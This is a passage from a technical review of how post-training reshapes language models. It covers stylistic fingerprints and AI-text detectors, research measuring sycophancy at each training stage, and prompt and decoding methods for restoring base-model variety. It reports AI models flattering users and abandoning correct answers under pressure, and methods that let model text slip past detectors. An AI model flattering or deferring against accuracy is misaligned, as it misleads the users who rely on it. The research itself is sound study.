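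This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI says the habit transferred during reinforcement learning, and that reusing the model's replies as SFT data could then reinforce it. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins. In such a pipeline, a reward can lead one model to use a word more often and the next model can learn it by imitation, so the habit may not have a single cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent's prompt.

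### Identifying a model from its text

Differences in style are large enough to identify the model. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 outputs per model to identify the source, then tested it on another 1,000 per model. It told ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart 97.1% of the time. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) had already shown that much simpler detectors, decision trees using counts of short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech, performed almost as well as the best neural ones.

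Sun and colleagues changed the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier for each kind of change to find where the signal lies.

| Text given to the classifier | Four post-trained models | Their base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order, no punctuation or Markdown | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 92.2% | 71.7% |
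| Translated into Chinese | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Classifiers can tell which model wrote a reply mostly from its word choice, since they stay accurate when word order is removed. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, and Claude "according to the text". But the classifiers also stay accurate after translation, which replaces every word, so the models must also differ in what they mention and how much detail they give. Paraphrasing a reply to hide its origin changes the wording but leaves much of the content and level of detail intact. These classifiers had paraphrases in their training data, though, so one trained only on original replies might still fail to identify the source of a paraphrase.

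The base models' 87.3% means that pretraining also creates recognizable differences between models. SFT can largely remove them. When Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). They also trained one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, separately on replies from Llama and from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. Neither experiment used a reward, so imitation alone can give a model most of a recognizable style. A model trained on ChatGPT's replies can therefore have habits that ChatGPT got from its reward, without itself being trained on that reward.

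### Whether detectors recognize base-model text

Commercial detectors of AI text seem to respond largely to post-training. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave models the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages and ran only the continuations through two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the detectors gave average probabilities of 96.7% and 98.8% that a person had written the text. For the post-trained version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gap was similar for Qwen3 8B, and for both models when an AI wrote the opening sentence.

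Xu and colleagues also trained the post-trained models further on educational web pages, without using detectors in the training, and the models' continuations regained much of their lost human-likeness. This supports the idea that the detectors pick up the style of post-training, but it is only behavioural evidence of reversal.

Base-model text is harder to detect than post-trained text, but detectors can still do better than chance. *SPADE* (2026) tested its own detector on three model families and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. The average AUROC was 94.4% for post-trained models and 77.6% for base models, compared with 50% for random guessing.

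*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compared models with human authors on several dimensions of style, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human authors overall. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which the benchmark counts as a base model, did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding). A base model's text may therefore resemble human writing only if the software samples from the model's full distribution.

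Post-trained text also varies in how easy it is to detect. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on text that one post-trained model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, wrote with and without instructions. Existing detectors that use statistical measures, without training on labelled examples, did much worse when the model was following instructions than when it was continuing a passage. These detectors look for text that is unusually predictable to a language model, and they probably do worse because they don't have access to the instruction that made the text predictable. A detector trained on assistants' replies can instead learn their style, which would explain why the two kinds of detector fail on different text.

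## Sycophancy measured at each training stage

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the cost of accuracy or candour. In measurements at successive checkpoints, base models already move towards an answer that a user suggests, and other kinds of sycophancy grow at midtraining, SFT, DPO or RLVR, depending on the model. Researchers often attribute sycophancy to preference training, since people who compare replies may favour the one that agrees with them, but these results support only part of that explanation.

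### The earlier disagreement

The first measurements of sycophancy across training stages conflicted, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But that year the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

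In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in preference data. In a dataset from Anthropic, whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. This is good evidence that preference training can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether models were already sycophantic before that training.

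### When optimization increases agreement

Since the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weights each reply by exp(r/β), sycophancy rises if sycophantic replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. Shapira and colleagues reduce their covariance formula to a simpler one for replies that either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree, and let m_agree and m_correct be the average of exp(r/β) within each group. Training then changes the share by

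p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Suppose, with invented numbers, that β = 0.5 and the starting model agrees 40% of the time. Every correction scores 1, a fifth of the agreeing replies score 2, and the rest score 0. Then m_agree is 11.7 and m_correct is 7.4, so agreement rises from 40% to 51%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise agreement to 1.6%, because there would be few agreeing replies to amplify.

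Because the starting model is usually the SFT model, the theorem does not cover whatever sycophancy SFT has already added.

In this analysis, the direction of the change in sycophancy under weak optimization depends on whether agreeing or correcting replies have the higher average reward. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, the difference between the two averages has the same sign as the labelers' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction. Labelers could therefore choose agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favours correction, if they favoured correction by a large enough margin in the remaining pairs.

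To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several replies from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. They had sorted the prompts using replies from a different model, so this is a fair test of whether the reward difference predicts the direction of the change. The results are less informative about how common the problem is in practice, because the scored replies were written under instructions to agree or correct.

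Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β ln(m_agree / m_correct))

This gives the distribution closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all those that agree no more often than the starting model. In the example, λ is 0.23 and agreement returns to 40%, but the distribution still differs from the starting model's. Replies that score 2 rise from a fifth of the agreeing replies before training to 93% afterwards, with or without the penalty.

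Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with the correction. That would require a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect one may learn to exploit its mistakes. They note that Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy by applying a similar penalty when choosing the best of several replies.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training, in an account that Shapira and colleagues cite. This fits the theorem, but the evidence comes from a deployed system, and outsiders can't compare versions that differ only in that weight.

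### Three benchmarks at every checkpoint

The most direct way to find where sycophancy arises in training is to test each checkpoint of an open model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues did this for three models on three benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. The questions cover school mathematics and medicine. Another model invents a wrong answer, and the user puts it forward in four ways, from a plain objection to a fabricated journal article. Half of these messages follow the model's answer, and half come before the question in a fresh prompt.
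- The Perez benchmark measures agreement with opinions. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would score about 50%.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies. The preference stage is DPO for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3.

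| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
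| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In the table, each base model abandoned correct answers more often than any checkpoint trained from it, but the rate did not fall at every stage. SmolLM3's rate was 24.5% at a midtraining checkpoint between the base model and SFT, and SFT raised it to 53.4%.

The totals also combine subjects on which the rates changed differently. From the base model to the final one, Tülu 3's rate fell from 54.6% to 24.6% on mathematics but rose from 61.2% to 71.9% on medicine. SmolLM3's rate also fell on mathematics and rose on medicine, while Olmo 3's fell on both. Post-training may have made these models better at checking calculations but no better at defending medical facts.

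Agreement with opinions grew at a different stage in each model. In SmolLM3, it reached 96.1% at midtraining, before SFT. In Tülu 3, it rose 12.7 points at SFT and 7.2 at DPO. Olmo 3's biggest increase, 11.7 points, came from RLVR, after preference training.

Social sycophancy rose mainly at SFT. On open-ended requests for advice, SFT raised the share of Olmo 3's replies that comforted the user from 26.4% to 83.9%, compared with 19.3% of human replies. But the base model already accepted the user's framing in 85.8% of its replies, compared with 63.3% of human replies.

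Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. This is weak evidence that SFT is the source, because the measure seems to respond to cheerful or personal text as well as to sycophancy. In two of the models, the top dataset consisted of math problems about named characters, and a typical high-scoring example from Tülu 3 was a calculation of what a Mr. Johnson would spend at a swimming pool. In all three models, the preferred replies in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones, as one would expect if preference training contributes to sycophancy.

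### How far a suggestion moves a model

A change of answer depends both on how much the user influences the model and on how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues separated the two by reading the probabilities of the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. For a model's own answer a and a wrong option x that the user suggests, they define

lead = ln p(a) − ln p(x), without the suggestion

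push = the lead without the suggestion − the lead with it

The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a suggestion pushes two models by 2 nats, the one with a lead of 1 nat changes its answer and the one with a lead of 6 nats keeps it, even though the user influenced both equally.

The tests covered 13 checkpoints from five model families. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's favored answer by 2 to 20, depending on the family and the questions, while accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. Because of this larger lead, the post-trained models changed fewer answers when the suggestion came before the question, even though the suggestion pushed them no less strongly.

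Every base model was already sensitive to who made the suggestion. Yao and colleagues tested ten pairs of sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and found that each base model and its released descendants ranked the two the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Deference explains only part of a suggestion's effect, because even the sentence "One of the listed options is B" made B more likely. In the base models, a professor's opinion added only about one nat to that effect. Post-training increased this addition to between two and four nats in three families and left it roughly unchanged in Llama 3.1 and its descendants.

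The results changed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of. When the user replied with a specific wrong answer, post-trained models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several adopted it almost as readily when they had been sure of their own answer, which suggests they were complying with the user rather than weighing the suggestion as evidence.

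Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached a different conclusion about suggestions in the prompt. They gave base and post-trained models identical multiple-choice prompts with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and incorrect worked examples. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched to the wrong answer on 11 questions, against about 5,950 for the post-trained version. In three other families, the base model switched 1% to 4% as often as the post-trained one. In Qwen2.5, however, the base model switched more often, on 5,580 questions against 3,680. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter and write some of its pretraining data, but could not test whether this explained the difference.

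The prompt format may explain much of this conflict. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares models with the format held fixed and suggests that comparisons in chat format, including Gupta and colleagues', can make a mechanism produced by pretraining look like a product of post-training. The template can't explain all of the conflict, because Yao and colleagues' base models still responded to suggestions inside a template. But Yao and colleagues placed the word "Answer:" directly before the letter, which gives a base model a much clearer cue to choose an option.

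Measurements inside the models also suggest that post-training strengthens a mechanism behind sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early heads with the largest effect on sycophantic agreement in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads that were strongest after post-training exaggerates the growth, but they already had an effect in the base model.

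### A rise at DPO from neutral-looking data

Olmo 3 7B is the clearest case of preference training causing sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 general-knowledge questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways without naming another answer. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32% of the time. RLVR then left the rate about the same.

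In nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred reply comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected reply from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On Blank and colleagues' test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone raised Olmo 3's sycophancy rate to 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies lowered it to 0.6%, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the two models drives the effect.

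Blank and colleagues repeated the training with other pairs of models, in which one model wrote the preferred replies and the other wrote the rejected ones. The logarithm of the ratio of the first model's sycophancy rate to the second's explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that train on a contrast between replies matched or exceeded DPO's increase.

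The pairs do not appear to reward sycophancy. Only 4% contain more than one exchange, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A judge model labeled 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that reply was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it treats each prompt separately and the increase appears on a kind of prompt that the data barely contain. Perhaps a model that learns to write more like Qwen3-32B also picks up its tendency to back down.

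Filtering out the 60,000 training pairs that a standard attribution method ranked as most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it, and about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a follow-up in which removing 30,000 pairs with a different filter reduced sycophancy only slightly.

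DPO does not always raise sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage in the official Tülu 3 models, whose preference data contained replies from a mixed pool of models. When they replaced those replies with ones from the two Qwen models, Tülu 3's sycophancy rate more than doubled.

### Why the studies disagree

DPO increased Olmo 3's sycophancy by 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' study and by about 20 in Blank and colleagues', although both tested the same checkpoints. The main reason is probably that they defined sycophancy differently. In SycEval, which Yang and colleagues used, the user always proposes a specific wrong answer, and the SFT model already gave in 60.5% of the time. In Blank and colleagues' test, the user only objects, which leaves far more room for an increase. When Blank and colleagues tried objections that named a wrong answer,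 every model became more sycophantic.

The same distinction helps reconcile the results for base models. Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It abandoned 59% of its correct answers on SycEval. In Yao and colleagues' study, it abandoned about half when the user named an alternative, but no more than 20% when the user only objected.

Some of those changes may not be sycophancy. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They showed each model a moral question, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and supplied its first verdict instead of letting it generate one. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B gave the opposite verdict 46%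 of the time after only a neutral remark. SycEval has no such control, so its high rates for base models probably include a good deal of inconsistency that isn't sycophancy.

Huang and Cai found that most models changed their verdicts under pressure before post-training began, even after subtracting the changes that followed a neutral remark. In Olmo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points before midtraining and by 59 points 2,000 steps into midtraining, when instruction data had entered the mix. In Apertus 8B, the main increase came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Across 29 lines of training, this effect typically changed by 11 points, up or down, between the base and final models. These results fit poorly with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers under pressure. The discrepancy may arise because models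 change a verdict someone else wrote for them more readily than an answer they generated themselves.

Base models also write many replies that are hard to score. After Yang and colleagues discarded incoherent or irrelevant replies on ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies remained. This filtering raised the share of the Olmo 3 base model's advice that comforted the user from 26.4% to 47.1%, which cut the apparent effect of SFT from 57 points to 37. Replies that pass such a filter are probably also the ones most like an assistant's. In a separate test, models judged whether people who described a dispute were in the wrong. Olmo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of the people whom the online community had blamed, while SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%. Each model gave almost everyone the same verdict, so neither figure measures sycophancy.

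The prompt format can affect the results even when the replies are readable. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, using plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels changed whether the base OLMo 2 model gave more weight to the user or to a professor.

The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI models to grade free-form replies. Their SycEval judge sorted replies into correct, incorrect and erroneous, and they counted only a change from correct to incorrect as sycophancy. This method would have understated sycophancy in a base model that wandered off topic after an objection and overstated it in one that rambled and ended on a wrong number. Yao and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Huang and Cai avoided this problem by mainly measuring the probability the model gave to a letter or verdict, but such measurements miss flattery and may not predict what the model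 would write in a longer reply.

### What a return to the base distribution would change

Returning a model to its base distribution would probably remove much of the comforting and the reluctance to give direct advice, which grow mainly during SFT. It would also undo the increase that DPO caused in Olmo 3. In the families that Yao and colleagues tested, it would remove most of the tendency to back down when a user merely objects.

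A model restored to its base behavior would still be swayed by suggested answers and readily accept a user's framing. In Yang and colleagues' three models, agreement with the user's opinions would fall from over 90% to about 72%, still well above the neutral 50%. On mathematics, a restored model might do worse than the assistant because it would hold to its answers less firmly. Tülu 3's base model abandoned more than twice as many correct answers as the final version.

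The result would also depend on which base model one returned to. Perfectly recovering Olmo 3's official base model would bring back the sycophancy that appeared at midtraining, while returning to the checkpoint from before midtraining would avoid most of it.

The set of questions on which a model yields to pressure would change more than its average rate of yielding. Huang and Cai used each checkpoint to predict which questions a released model would yield on, after accounting for how models behaved without pressure. Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a different assistant built on the same base model removed 19%. Across six released models from shared bases, the base model never removed more than 15%. A recovered model could therefore match its base's average sycophancy but yield on different questions, so a test of recovery should compare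 the two models question by question. A low average doesn't prove recovery either, because Blank and colleagues reached a rate of 0.6% in Olmo 3 by adding a round of preference training with the labels reversed.

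## Changing the context or the decoding and leaving the weights alone

Attempts to undo post-training take the least compute when they leave the weights alone and change only the text a model receives or the way software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. These methods can restore much of the lost variety, but none has recovered the base model's distribution, and several need a copy of the base model to work.

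### Entropy by role and author

Post-training lowers entropy much more in some contexts than in others. Asvin G. and Lindsey collected replies to the same 20 prompts from five post-trained models and ran every model on every reply. Each model had its lowest entropy on the replies it had written. Across model families, they found that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on every model's replies.

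Authorship accounts for only part of the gap between chat replies (a median of 0.02 nats) and web text (1.74) in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The effect of authorship depends on model size and training stage. It was absent in models of about 2B parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at 70B. The base model of Olmo 3 32B showed essentially no effect. After SFT, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when the text appeared as an assistant's turn, but higher entropy when it appeared as a user's turn or without a template. After DPO, entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats, and RLVR increased the difference, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

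Part of the explanation is a feedback loop. Let H be the entropy of a model's prediction and S the surprise of the token that follows, −ln p. When tokens come from the model's own distribution, S equals H on average. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying surprise to fixed contexts and found that the next entropy changed roughly as

ΔH/H ≈ a (S − H)/H + b

The slope a was similar for the base and post-trained models, so a surprising token raises the entropy of the next prediction in both. But b was near zero for the base model and for the post-trained model on web text, and strongly negative for the post-trained model in chat format, so in a chat entropy falls even after a token of average surprise.

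A post-trained model can have higher entropy on web text without having gone back to its base distribution there. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) counted the tokens to which Llama 2 models gave a probability above one in 100 million. On text written by people, the RLHF versions spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, but they predicted that text worse.

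### Base and post-trained models on the same documents

In a direct test, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2, OLMo and their RLHF versions assign to the same documents. The documents came from nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, and news stories published after the models were built. The RLHF models predicted all nine worse than the base models did, even the collections of instructions and assistant conversations, so a familiar format was evidently not enough to close the gap.

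*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, to compare 66 pairs of models before and after fine-tuning. The median KL divergence was 0.40 bits per byte, or very roughly 1.1 nats per token. Random pairs of models of the same type were 0.95 bits per byte apart, and random pairs of any type were 2.2 bits per byte apart.

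By this estimate, a fine-tuned model is much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model, but the 66 pairs include fine-tuning of every kind, not just to train assistants. The estimate is also indirect, since it is half the variance across passages of the difference between two models' log-probabilities. A model whose log-probability fell by the same number of nats on every passage would therefore score zero. On the same scale, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits moved it by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, though such rounding usually does little harm to a model's abilities.

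*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used OLMo 2's base and final models to score stories generated by the model from each training stage. The final model assigned the base model's stories a log-probability 0.434 nats per token lower than the base model did. It assigned higher log-probabilities than the base model to stories by the SFT model (by 0.121), the DPO model (by 0.567) and itself (by 0.581). If the stories were sampled from the models' full distributions, the 0.434 gap estimates the KL divergence D(base‖post) and the 0.581 gap estimates D(post‖base).

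*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared published short stories with models' continuations of them. The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as unpredictable to a model as its own, and this ratio was higher after post-training. The ratio can rise because a model's own text becomes more predictable, because human text becomes less so, or both.

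### Removing the chat template

Since the chat template lowers entropy, leaving it out should restore some variety. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five post-trained models on the same requests, with the full template and as bare text. Variety was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, the average dissimilarity between ten continuations rose from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

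Yun and colleagues also tried formats between the full chat template and the bare request. Replacing the template's special tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain "user" and "assistant" labels increased it more, but still gave much less variety than the bare request, so the dialogue layout matters as well as the tokens. Keeping the template and asking for more variety also usually gave less variety than the bare request. On the same kind of story, it raised a small Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare request.

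To study the cost, they trained Llama-3.2-3B by SFT with a template and tested it in both formats. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT, no template | After SFT, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.1 | 48.8 | 48.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2 | 23.9 | 39.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 25.6 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
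| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 18.0 | 16.5 | 30.9 |
| Pronoun resolution (WSC273) | 81.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 |

On all six benchmarks, the trained model scored closer to its base without the template than with it, though the difference on MMLU is negligible. This suggests that much of what SFT taught this model takes effect only in the format it was trained on. The evidence is limited to the behaviour of one small model that had no preference training, and models with similar scores can have quite different distributions.

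Yun and colleagues blame the template's structure for the loss of variety, but another of their results suggests that the structure may be only part of the cause. They trained a second copy of the model on bare instructions, with no template, and tested it the same way. On two of the three story tasks, it kept less than a third of the variety that the first model had gained from dropping its template. Some of that gain may therefore come from using any format that doesn't match the training.

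Giving the model a document to continue does not remove the assistant's style either. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base and post-trained models the same openings of news articles, essays, scientific abstracts, opinion pieces and stories. They kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI text, against 9.2% of the base models'. In all five genres, the base models' text also had more word-for-word overlap with a large collection of text from before 2023. (Prompting reportedly failed on gpt-oss-20b as well.)

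Anand and colleagues had more success by editing the model's internal activations as it wrote. They averaged the activations of a post-trained model and its base over 25 examples, took the difference as a direction v of length one, and removed that direction from each activation x:

x′ = x − (x · v) v

In 8 of 11 models, this edit cut the share of text that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points. In Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B it cut the share by less than 6 points, so a single direction does not capture the shift in every model. The layer that supplied the direction was also chosen partly using Pangram, although other detectors mostly rated the edited text as less like AI writing too. Nobody compared the edited models' probabilities with the base models', and passing a detector does not show that a model has recovered its base model's distribution.

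### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) keep the assistant format but change the request. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with a probability for each. They argue that a model with little variety left gives the most typical response to any request. It therefore gives much the same joke whenever it is asked for one, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list.

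The Verbalized Sampling paper tested the method on poems with the 70B Tülu 3 models, measuring variety by the average dissimilarity among 30 poems per prompt. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary request, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, the model retained 66.8% of the base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 23.8% with the ordinary request.

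That is a large recovery for a change of prompt, but it is a ratio of two variety scores. The poems could be two thirds as varied as the base model's and still be very different from them. In an experiment that comes closer to testing the distribution, they asked models 40 questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, and compared how often the models gave each answer with how often it occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. Verbalized Sampling matched those frequencies more closely than ordinary requests did, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, word counts in a corpus are only a proxy for a base model's answers.

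Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list of answers. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary requests averaged 1.83, a plain request for five jokes averaged 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling averaged 3.01. The gain over a plain list was larger for poems (2.39 against 2.07) and stories (3.06 against 2.76). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8B Llama model and lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

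Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the loss of variety. People tend to like text that feels familiar, so preference data may reward typical replies even when they are no better. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the reply and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives

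p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among replies of equal quality, only the factor p_ref(y)^γ varies. Because γ is greater than 1, training makes likely replies even more likely. If γ = 2 and two equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, training raises the odds between them from 2:1 to 4:1.

To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated equally correct and checked whether the more probable reply got a higher rating for helpfulness. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to calculate the probabilities. This is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but we can't tell from it how much sharpening follows, because they fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply.

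The paper's results also limit how much the bias can explain. In the Tülu models, variety under the ordinary request fell by 24.6 points at SFT and by 10 points at DPO. SFT does not train on preferences between replies, so most of the loss came before this kind of bias could act through a reward.

### Raising the temperature

If post-training only sharpened the base distribution, a higher temperature might seem to reverse it. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p(v) with p(v)^(1/T), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution.

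Changing the temperature does not change the order of the tokens by probability. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the post-trained model's most probable token differed from the base model's at 22.3% of positions, so no temperature can recover the base distribution at those positions. Li and colleagues also found that Llama 2 Chat was worse than its base model at ranking the actual next word in narrative passages, a measure that depends only on the order of the probabilities.

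Even when both models rank the tokens in the same order, different contexts need different temperatures. Suppose the post-trained model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Recovering the base probabilities takes a temperature of about 5.4. The same temperature would distort the predictions in any context where the two models already agree.

Raising the temperature fails to recover the base model's distribution even when training has only sharpened whole replies, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula for equally good answers. For example, a base model might start a reply with token A 60% of the time and always finish it the same way. The other 40% of the time it starts with B, followed by one of four equally likely endings. The five replies have probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With γ = 2, squaring and rescaling gives 0.9 for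 the reply that starts with A and 0.025 for each of the others. A temperature of 2 would reverse this if applied to whole replies, but software applies it one token at a time, which turns the first token's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, not the original 0.6 and 0.4. Sharpening whole replies penalizes an opening whose probability is spread over many endings, and a token-by-token correction can't account for that.

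Sampling at a high temperature also selects more surprising tokens, which raise the entropy of later predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the entropy of base Llama-3.1-70B's predictions rose as it generated text at a high temperature but stayed about level at a temperature of 1.

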